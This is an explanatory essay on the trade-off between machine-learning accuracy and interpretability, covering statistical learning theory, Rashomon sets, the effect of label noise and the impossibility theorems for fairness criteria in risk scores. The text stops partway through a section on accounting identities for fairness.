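# The trade-off between model performance and interpretability, and why transparency, safety and non-discrimination are hard to optimise directly

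## Accuracy, interpretability and goals that cannot be fully measured

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts use them to estimate who will commit another crime. People want these estimates to be accurate, but they also want to understand how the model produces them, and to know that the system is safe and does not discriminate against anyone because of the group they belong to.

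Many researchers believe that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so the most accurate models are the hardest to understand. Others think this belief is mostly wrong. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because researchers can measure accuracy numerically, but no number fully captures interpretability, safety or non-discrimination.

### How training works, and why performance is easy to score

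Most of the debate concerns supervised learning. Developers start with a set of examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ (a loan applicant's record, say) with a known answer $y$ (whether the applicant repaid). The model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction $f(x)$ lies from the right answer, and training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

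$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The search for a neural network's parameters, which can number in the billions, proceeds in small steps. The training program computes the loss, works out which way to adjust each parameter to lower it, makes a small adjustment and repeats. The loss depends only on the model's predictions and the answers in the training data, so two versions that predict equally well get the same loss, even if a person can understand only one of them.

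A model can reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so developers hold other examples back and test the finished model on those. The result is the model's performance, which they report as an accuracy, an error rate or a loss. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that such scores require only the predictions and the correct answers, so anyone can compute them for every supervised model. The same test can therefore rank a two-line rule against an enormous network. Lipton infers that if people have seen the score and still ask for an interpretation, they must want something that the score leaves out.

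### What it would mean to understand a model

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, but concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed some 400 publications and found no common definition or general metric. They define explainability relative to an audience, since an explanation that is clear to an engineer may mean nothing to a patient.

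Lipton responded to the confusion over interpretability by dividing the idea into parts. One part, which he calls transparency, concerns how the model itself works and has three levels.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole and requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It could refer to the size of the model or the length of a single calculation. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, might need only twelve questions for any one applicant and still have 4,096 end points. A person could easily follow one case through it but could not keep the whole tree in mind.

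Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a tree might cover all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns against taking such meanings at face value. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

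Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Training a linear model will provably settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote.

The split makes it hard to rank models by interpretability. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a very long rule list may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Linear models often need heavily hand-engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, and those inputs can be so contrived that the weights no longer mean much. So a developer can gain on one level and lose on another, with no agreed way to weigh the two. In policy debates, transparency usually has a wider meaning than Lipton's. It is the goal that people who use a system, oversee it or live with its decisions can inspect its workings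 and reasons.

The other part of Lipton's scheme is post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. It might be a sentence, a list of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that most affect the result. Developers can add these explanations without changing the model, so they give up no accuracy. Lipton notes that people explain themselves in much this way, since they may make a decision by one process and justify it by another.

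Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. In one of Rudin's examples, a map of the evidence that a photograph of a dog contains a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

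Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead of black-box models. The developer restricts the form of an interpretable model from the start so that people can read it directly. A black-box model is either too complicated for any human to follow or kept secret by a company.

### Goals that nobody can write down in full

People may want to look inside a model that already scores well because the score can leave out goals that are hard to measure. Lipton gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law at once. An employer can put some figure on productivity, but Lipton writes that ethics and legality typically "cannot be directly optimized", because nobody knows how to express them as a simple function that returns a number.

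Doshi-Velez and Kim turn this observation into an argument for interpretability. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People want more from a system than good performance on its task. Safety and non-discrimination are among the further criteria.
2. Unlike accuracy, these criteria often resist complete quantification. Engineers can write thousands of tests for a semi-autonomous car, but they may be unable to list every test that safe operation requires. A lender may be unable to list every confound that could make a credit score discriminatory, a confound being a hidden link between the data and the outcome that distorts what the model learns.
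3. The problem as written down for the machine therefore has a gap in it, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. Developers cannot train a model on a criterion that is missing from the objective, and they cannot test for it either.
4. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning is sound by the criteria that nobody managed to write down. Interpretability is the fallback.

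Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of estimating a missile's position from several sensors. The estimate may be quite uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it formally. They can do the same for a model trained on too little data. More data reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't address a harm that no one thought to include. Another of their examples is a medical system that optimises cholesterol levels. Even if its predictions are certain, it may be solving the wrong problem because it ignores whether patients will stick to the treatments it recommends.

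Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge several limits to the argument. Some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long study and use have earned trust. Their examples include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They also grant that researchers on fairness and privacy have formalised their criteria and made rapid progress without help from interpretability. They reply that a formal rule covers only what its author had in mind, so a developer can write in protection for particular groups and still miss a bias that no one considered. For example, word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, contained gender bias that nobody intended and that researchers noticed only afterwards.

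The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support. It assumes that people reading an explanation will notice problems they could not have listed in advance. This is plausible, since recognising a fault is often easier than foreseeing it, but only experiments with people can test it. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation, ranging from tests with expert users on real tasks to formal proxies that involve no people.

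### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that cannot be measured directly. The usual proxy for interpretability is sparsity, which means that a model has few non-zero parts, such as weights, inputs or branches. Rudin argues that sparsity is often useful for structured data because people can handle only about seven things at once, but that it is not useful in every domain. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one could compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few example cases.

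Proxies work tolerably well when people only observe them, but problems start when people try to optimise them. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example from Hanoi. In the spring of 1902, French officials there, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. The corpses piled up and became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay one cent per tail instead. Soon people saw rats without tails running through the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, they released the now worthless animals, and the rat population surged.

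Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in connection with British monetary policy. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article on the auditing of British universities.

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is a little too strong. John and colleagues stress that the failure is often partial, and that how far the proxy drifts from the goal depends on whether anything in the system counteracts the drift. They also argue that this can happen without anyone cheating, because strong selection on an imperfect measure is enough to create pressure towards drift. This is why the law applies to machine learning, where the objective function is the proxy and the training process does the selecting.

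Interpretability has the same problem. If a company rewards its developers for building models with few inputs, they could combine forty raw measurements into one composite score and use that as the only input. A reader would then understand the model less than before. Lipton similarly worries that developers who tune post-hoc explanations until users feel satisfied may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

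### Where the falling curve came from

The idea that accuracy and interpretability trade off is often drawn as a downward-sloping curve, with interpretability on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The statistician Breiman (2001) gave the best-known written statement of this idea in the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. One culture assumes a simple equation for how nature produced the data. The other, which Breiman defended, treats nature as a black box and aims only for good predictions.

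Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree of court delays that singled out one slow district, and afterwards he overheard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet. A random forest, which grows perhaps a hundred trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote, got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since nobody can trace a result through a hundred trees. He concluded that accuracy and simplicity are "in conflict" and called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. He advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model later.

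Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all ten. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 6.2% on images of handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records. His comparison of accuracy was based on these measurements, while his grades for interpretability were his own judgement.

The picture owes much of its fame to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In August 2016 the agency invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Its invitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. A day later the programme's manager presented slides to prospective applicants, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). One chart plotted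 families of models by prediction accuracy and explainability. Neither axis had a scale, and the slide was labelled "notional".

Rudin objects that the chart was not drawn from data, and DARPA's managers never claimed it was. In 2019 Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, again called it a notional graph. They added that it would be convenient to measure a model's explainability automatically, but that the only way to assess an explanation is to see whether it helps the people who use it. Test scores could have supplied the performance values on the vertical axis, but there were no measurements of explainability to plot on the horizontal axis.

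The drawing spread anyway. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues published their own version, which they called tentative, and added a region to show how much explanation methods might improve the trade-off. They qualify the picture in their text, where they expect a trade-off only if the pattern to be learned is complex and the data are varied and plentiful enough for a complex model to exploit.

Breiman and DARPA's managers hold that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to understand, so anyone who wants an interpretable model must usually give up some accuracy or invent a better method. Rudin (2025) answers in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this dilemma is "not generally true", and that on most noisy tabular datasets a very small model performs about as well as a black box.

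## Statistical theory of what interpretability costs in accuracy

Breiman and Rudin disagree about a general claim that is hard to settle by mathematical proof, because a proof needs definitions and interpretability has no agreed definition. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) avoid this problem by leaving interpretability undefined. They ask what happens to accuracy when somebody insists on an interpretable model, whatever that person means by the word.

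### Interpretability as a restriction on learning

Training is a search through a collection of candidate models, which learning theorists call a hypothesis class and write as $\mathcal{H}$. The class might contain all decision trees, or all neural networks of a certain size. Dziugaite and colleagues suppose that somebody can judge whether each candidate is interpretable. The candidates that pass make up a smaller class, $\mathcal{H}_I$, inside $\mathcal{H}$. Requiring interpretability means searching $\mathcal{H}_I$ instead of $\mathcal{H}$.

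Almost any standard of interpretability can define $\mathcal{H}_I$. The set could contain the decision trees below a certain depth, the neural networks in which most weights are zero, or even the image classifiers whose saliency maps would look sensible to a panel of human annotators, although that last set would be hard to describe mathematically. The main requirement is that $\mathcal{H}_I$ not depend on the training examples, because the proofs fail if it does.

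The theory is about a model's risk, which is the probability that the model $h$ misclassifies a new case from the same source as the training data:

$$R(h)=\Pr[h(x)\neq y]$$

Let $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ be the lowest risk of any model in the class. Let $\hat h$ be the model that training selects because it makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Its risk splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

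The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class, and more data cannot reduce it. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using a limited sample, in which some models look better than they are.

Restricting the search can never lower the approximation error. Every model in $\mathcal{H}_I$ also belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, so the best model in $\mathcal{H}$ is at least as good as the best one in $\mathcal{H}_I$:

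$$R^*(\mathcal{H})\le R^*(\mathcal{H}_I)$$

The two are equal if one of the best models happens to be interpretable.

The estimation error can fall, because a smaller class has fewer models that might fit the sample by luck. To make this precise, Dziugaite and colleagues look at the gap between a model's error rate on the training sample and its true risk. These gaps can mislead the search in two ways. The selected model may be worse than it looks, and the best model may look worse than it is. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the largest gap for any model in the class. The largest gap in $\mathcal{H}_I$ cannot exceed the largest gap in $\mathcal{H}$, again because one class contains the other. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest gap is no more than

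$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the class's VC dimension, and $O$ omits a constant factor. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class's models can label in every possible way. Four times as much data halves the limit, and a class with a smaller VC dimension has a lower limit for the same amount of data.

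In a hypothetical example, the best interpretable model has a risk of 12% and the best model in the full class has a risk of 8%.

| | Interpretable class | Full class |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 12% | 8% |
| Estimation error, little data | 3 points | 9 points |
| **Risk, little data** | **15%** | **17%** |
| Estimation error, much data | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| **Risk, much data** | **12.5%** | **9%** |

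The restriction adds four points of approximation error in both cases. It reduces estimation error by six points when data are scarce, which makes the interpretable class more accurate overall, but by only half a point when data are plentiful, which makes it less accurate. If the VC dimension of the full class is finite, its estimation error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, eventually leaving only the four-point difference in approximation error. How much data is enough depends on the class. A few thousand examples may be plenty for choosing among short decision trees but far too few for choosing among large networks.

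Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. Researchers who reported a trade-off and those who reported that interpretable models did better could therefore both be right about their own data.

The argument for the interpretable class is weaker than the argument against it, because the inequality for approximation error always holds, while the one for estimation error only compares worst cases. A training procedure may find a model in the full class whose gap is much smaller than the worst. The restriction can even make estimation harder. If the full class contains a nearly perfect model, the limit on the gap may shrink in proportion to $1/m$, much faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$. An interpretable class with no such model loses this faster rate.

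### The computational cost of a readable model

The analysis so far assumes that the search always finds the model with the fewest training errors. In practice it may not, and the shortfall is a further kind of error, called optimisation error. Dziugaite and colleagues use a textbook example to show that requiring interpretability can cause this error even when the best readable model is perfect.

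A rule made of three clauses is easy to read but hard to fit to data. A lender might, for example, approve anyone who is employed and has never defaulted, or who owns a home and has little debt, or who has a guarantor and some savings. As the number $n$ of yes-or-no facts about each applicant grows, no algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule of this form in a reasonable (polynomial) time unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP are different classes of computational problems.

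The task becomes easy if the answer may take a longer form. Anyone who satisfies the lender's rule must satisfy every statement that takes one condition from each clause, such as "is employed, or owns a home, or has a guarantor". There are eight such statements, and an applicant who satisfies all eight also satisfies the original rule. In general,

$$P\vee Q\vee S=\bigwedge_{p\in P}\;\bigwedge_{q\in Q}\;\bigwedge_{s\in S}(p\vee q\vee s)$$

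where $\vee$ means "or", $\wedge$ means "and", $P$, $Q$ and $S$ are the three clauses, and $p$, $q$ and $s$ are single conditions taken from them. A computer can therefore start with every possible three-part statement and cross out each one that some approved applicant fails. If any three-clause rule fits the training data perfectly, the surviving statements do too.

With twenty facts about each applicant, and their negations, there are $40^3=64{,}000$ statements to check, which a computer can do quickly. But the result can be hard to read, because it may contain thousands of statements that cannot always be condensed into three clauses. The longer form also needs more data. The known limit on the number of examples grows in proportion to $n^3$, compared with $n$ for the three-clause form.

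This result concerns the hardest cases, and many practical searches are manageable. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) present a decision tree with seven end points that predicts loan defaults about as accurately as the best black boxes they tried. Their software found it in 8.1 seconds. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that one such program took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-growing methods, although its trees were much sparser.

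Breiman gave decision trees a B for prediction, but he tested trees built by CART, a 1984 method that chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Rudin objects that he graded the algorithm rather than the class of trees, since an accurate tree may have existed that CART could not find. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from interpretability in 2001 may have been optimisation error, which faster computers have since reduced.

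### Why a simple model may already be among the best

Dziugaite and colleagues leave open how much the two approximation errors differ. Rudin and colleagues argue that the errors are nearly equal on many problems. Their argument starts from Breiman's observation, which he called the Rashomon effect, that many datasets have a multitude of different models with about the same error rate.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this observation into a definition. Let $\hat L(f)$ be a model's average loss on the training data and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen margin $\theta$ of the lowest:

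$$\hat R_{\text{set}}(\mathcal{H},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{H}:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

If loss is the error rate and the margin is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in this set.

The simplest version of the argument treats a class of simple models as a random sample from a more complex class. Suppose the complex class contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly as good as the best. The simple class would then need only 526 models for a 99% chance that its best training error is close to the lowest risk in the complex class. It would need 104 if 5% of the models were good, and 5,156 if only 0.1% were. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. It also uses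 the models' true risks, which nobody can observe, so a developer cannot check in advance whether the guarantee applies.

A more realistic version replaces the random sample with two assumptions. The first is that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within distance $\delta$ of it, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. The second is that the loss is smooth, so that models at a distance $\delta$ differ in loss by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. If the Rashomon set is packed with non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$, each ball contains at least one simple model, so there are at least as many simple and accurate models as balls. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls, which raises this minimum.

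Applied to the most accurate model alone, the first assumption already implies that some simple model has a loss at most $K\delta$ higher, however small the Rashomon set is. A large set adds more simple models to choose from. The result therefore depends mainly on whether simple models come close to the good complex ones. Rudin and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for decision trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones unless the deeper ones overfit. It may be false for other model classes, and Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

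They suggest an indirect test. If several very different training methods reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model. Rudin and colleagues tried seven methods on the loan data and got accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, even though the models relied on different inputs. One model depended heavily on the share of available credit that people were using, while another hardly used that input.

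### Why noisy data favour simple models

The size of the Rashomon set depends on the data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the many near-best models both to randomness that no model can remove and to the limits of a finite dataset. Better data can reduce only the second source, so near-ties between models that exist only for lack of data may disappear as more data arrives.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, concentrate on randomness in the outcomes, which they call noise. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, for example, and no record made at their release could show that. Semenova and colleagues propose a path from noise to simple models:

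1. Noisy outcomes make a model's loss vary more from case to case.
2. The training sample then becomes a poorer guide to true performance, and complex models overfit.
3. Developers notice the overfitting on held-out data and switch to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one, so there may be an even simpler model among them.

They prove the first step for several kinds of noise and the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also found that Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets fell as the class became more complex. In another experiment, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of near-best trees of limited depth increased, on average, with the amount of noise.

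A weakness of the path is that its fourth step compares simple models only with the best model in their own class. The comparison with complex models depends on step three, where the held-out data must already favour the simpler class. Semenova and colleagues also concede that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, later worked out how strong the effect is in one case. Suppose a model's error rate is $L$ on clean labels, and chance then flips each label with probability $\rho$, where $\rho$ is less than one half. The model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or if it was right before and the label flipped. Its new error rate is

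$$L(1-\rho)+(1-L)\rho=\rho+(1-2\rho)L$$

Noise therefore shrinks every difference in error rate between models by the factor $1-2\rho$. If two models have error rates of 10% and 14% and noise flips a quarter of the labels at random, their error rates become 30% and 32%, which halves the gap.

Developers often train by minimising the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda C(f)$, where $C(f)$ is the model's complexity, such as the number of end points in a tree. Since noise shrinks the differences in error but not the penalty, training on noisy labels is equivalent to training on clean labels with a larger penalty:

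$$\frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}$$

Flipping a quarter of the labels doubles the penalty, and flipping 40% multiplies it by five. The result holds for any class of models and any measure of complexity, but it assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, whereas real errors may be concentrated in one group of people. For finite datasets, the result describes the average over many random draws of the noise, not any single draw.

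Boner and colleagues also prove that if noise changes which model is optimal, the new optimal model is simpler but makes more errors on the clean labels. This complicates the case for simple models when the noise comes from clerical mistakes. The developer then cares about the clean labels, so the simpler model is worse at the real task, and a test on the same faulty records will understate how much worse. The result doesn't matter when the outcome itself is partly a matter of chance, because there are no cleaner labels for the model to get wrong.

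The argument also gives less support for simple models where there is little noise. Rudin puts vision and language in this category, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and says that enormously complex neural networks dominate both fields. The theory gives no reason to expect that a simple model will be among the best there, but it does not prove that interpretable models must do worse.

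The word "simple" also has different meanings in this debate. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including optimised trees and generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve for each input. Rudin reads Breiman as meaning only linear models and CART trees. A linear model must change its estimate of the risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, while a GAM can let the estimated risk fall with age and then level off. In the terms of Dziugaite and colleagues, Breiman and Rudin chose different versions of $\mathcal{H}_I$, and Breiman's could have a large approximation error on data where Rudin's has almost none.

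### Putting a price on interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) give each model an interpretability score instead of classifying it as interpretable or not. The score is based on how people read models, usually taking in a linear model one coefficient at a time and a tree one split at a time. They call each such addition an interpretable step, and a sequence of steps from an empty model to the finished one an interpretable path.

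The simplest score, $\mathcal{L}(m)$, is the number of steps in the shortest path to the model $m$. It reproduces the usual proxies, since it counts the non-zero coefficients of a linear model and the splits of a tree. If $c(m)$ is the model's prediction error, the developer can look for the most accurate model with a score of at most $\ell$:

$$\min_{m}\;c(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}(m)\le\ell$$

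Solving this problem for every value of $\ell$ gives a curve of the lowest achievable error at each level of interpretability. This curve is the price of interpretability for a particular dataset, class of models and score.

Counting steps misses something, as Bertsimas and colleagues show with a model that estimates a child's age from height and weight. In standardised units, the most accurate formula is

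$$\text{age}=2.12\times\text{height}-0.94\times\text{weight}$$

The model that predicts a child's age from both height and weight has a mean squared error of 0.25. A reader who starts with height has a rough but sensible model after one step, with an error of 1.13. If the reader starts with weight instead, the first model implies that heavier children are younger, and its error of 4.74 is worse than the 2.04 of a model with no inputs. Both paths have two steps, but the one that starts with height is surely easier to follow.

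Bertsimas and colleagues therefore prefer a score that adds up the errors of all the models $m_1,\dots,m_K$ along the path:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^k c(m_k)$$

A model's score is the score of its best path. $\gamma$ sets how much the early steps count. A very large $\gamma$ favours models with the fewest steps, while a $\gamma$ close to zero favours paths whose first steps are as accurate as possible, even if the path becomes long.

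They applied this score to test results from Californian schools, starting with a model that used only the percentage of pupils who qualified for subsidised lunches. Its mean squared error was 0.122. In four steps, they added the district's average income, the percentage of pupils learning English and spending per pupil, and adjusted the original coefficient. The error fell to 0.097, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model using all ten inputs, so by this measure the more readable model was almost as accurate.

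The price of interpretability is only as meaningful as the interpretability score used to calculate it. Bertsimas and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 for the schools without testing which value matches people's experience of reading a model. The score also includes the final model's error, so reducing that error makes the model count as more interpretable. When $c$ is the error on the training data, loosening the limit $\ell$ can never raise the curve, because it only adds candidates. Performance on new cases can still get worse, as in the example with little data.

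### What the theory takes as given

None of these results shows which models people understand. Dziugaite and colleagues assume that somebody has already sorted the candidate models into interpretable and uninterpretable, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about where a model belongs. They also set aside the possibility that a model is understandable in some cases and not in others. More recent theory has the same gap. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) counts a model as interpretable if its complexity is below a threshold $k$, where complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. No general method can calculate that length, and somebody still has to choose $k$. A short program may also be hard to understand. The theorems hold for whichever models one counts as interpretable, so they cannot show that a proxy such as sparsity selects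 the right ones.

The theory also does not give the size of the accuracy gap on any real task. The 12% and 8% in the example above determine which model is more accurate when data are plentiful, but no theorem gives such figures for loans or medical scans. Researchers have to train both kinds of model and compare them, because the gap can vary widely even within one task. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, a system built mainly on interpretable rules had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than a black-box model's, and about two-thirds of the difference came from a difficult 14.2% of the kidneys.

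## Mathematical limits on fairness measures and proxy targets

Non-discrimination is hard to optimise directly, even though researchers have written exact definitions of it that a computer can check. There are several such definitions, and on most real data no model can satisfy them all. Even a well-defined measure can miss people or situations that nobody tested, and it may stop tracking the goal once developers optimise it.

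### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a model flags some defendants as high-risk, meaning that they are likely to reoffend, and a court wants to know whether it treats two groups of defendants fairly. Most fairness criteria compare the groups in one of three ways:

- **Equal selection rates.** The model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates.** The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the model flags anyway. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom it fails to flag. Both rates must be the same in the two groups.
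- **Equal meaning.** A flag or score implies the same chance of reoffending in either group. For yes-or-no flags, this means an equal positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. For scores, it usually means calibration within groups, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the last two criteria conflict if the groups have different base rates, where the base rate $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends. The proof only requires counting. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the model correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

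$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but $p$ is not, the false positive rates must differ. Here is an example with a PPV of 0.6, an FNR of 0.3 and 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
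| **False positive rate** | **47%** | **20%** |

The model is more than twice as likely to flag a person in group A who would not reoffend as such a person in group B. The developer can lower group A's false positive rate to 20%, but then the PPV or the FNR in that group must change. If the PPV stays at 0.6, the model has to miss 70% of the people in group A who reoffend, instead of 30%. If the FNR stays at 0.3, the PPV in group A rises to 0.78, so flagged people in group A are more likely to reoffend than flagged people in group B.

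Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They require that scores be calibrated within each group and that people with the same outcome get the same average score in both groups. A score can satisfy these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

To see why, let $y$ be the average score of people who reoffend and $x$ the average score of people who do not. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

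$$py+(1-p)x=p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, both equations can hold only when $y=1$ and $x=0$, which is perfect prediction. For yes-or-no flags, the exception also includes any model with a PPV of 1, which has no false positives in either group but may miss some people who reoffend.

The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. It holds even if the true probability of reoffending is known for every combination of recorded facts, so better data about those probabilities would not remove the conflict.

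Equal selection rates also conflict with the other two criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three criteria. If the groups have equal error rates and equal selection rates, the model must flag reoffenders no more often than non-reoffenders. If each score is equally common in both groups and implies the same chance of reoffending in each, the groups must reoffend at the same rate, which contradicts the assumption that base rates differ.

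### Choosing a criterion before training

A training program can reduce any of these disparities once someone has written it into the objective, but it cannot determine which one to reduce. Someone has to make that value judgement before optimisation starts.

There are reasons for choosing each fairness measure. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if scores are not calibrated within groups, a judge has an incentive to treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their group. If average scores differ between groups among people who do not reoffend, those in one group get higher scores on average although they have done nothing to deserve them. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions but are hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

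The choice also depends on what a flag leads to. False positives do the harm when a flag leads to a longer sentence, but when it leads to extra tutoring, the harm comes from false negatives, because pupils who need help don't get it. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and a model that meets a statistical criterion can still have unfair effects.

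One reply to the impossibility theorems is that exact equality is unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups and found many models that roughly equalised false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value at once. They confirmed this on five real datasets, and found that rough equality was often easier to achieve when there were only a few places or loans to give out.

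Allowing small differences between groups helps most when the groups have similar base rates or the model is accurate. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, and a model has a PPV of 82% and an FNR of 22.5% in the first group, and 78% and 17.5% in the second. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rates would be about 17.0% and 15.5%, so no measure would differ by more than five points. But in the earlier example, with base rates of 50% and 30% and a less accurate model, differences of five points in PPV and FNR still leave a gap of more than 17 points in the false positive rate. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted differences shrink to zero, the case must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction.

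Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, make the role of accuracy precise. For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole,

$$\delta_B+\delta_C=\text{MSE}\times\big[P(G{=}1\mid Y{=}1)-P(G{=}1\mid Y{=}0)\big]$$

Here $\delta_B$ is a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, and $\delta_C$ is a weighted sum of the gaps in outcomes among people with the same score. MSE is the score's mean squared error. The bracket measures how much more common group 1 is among people who reoffend than among people who do not.

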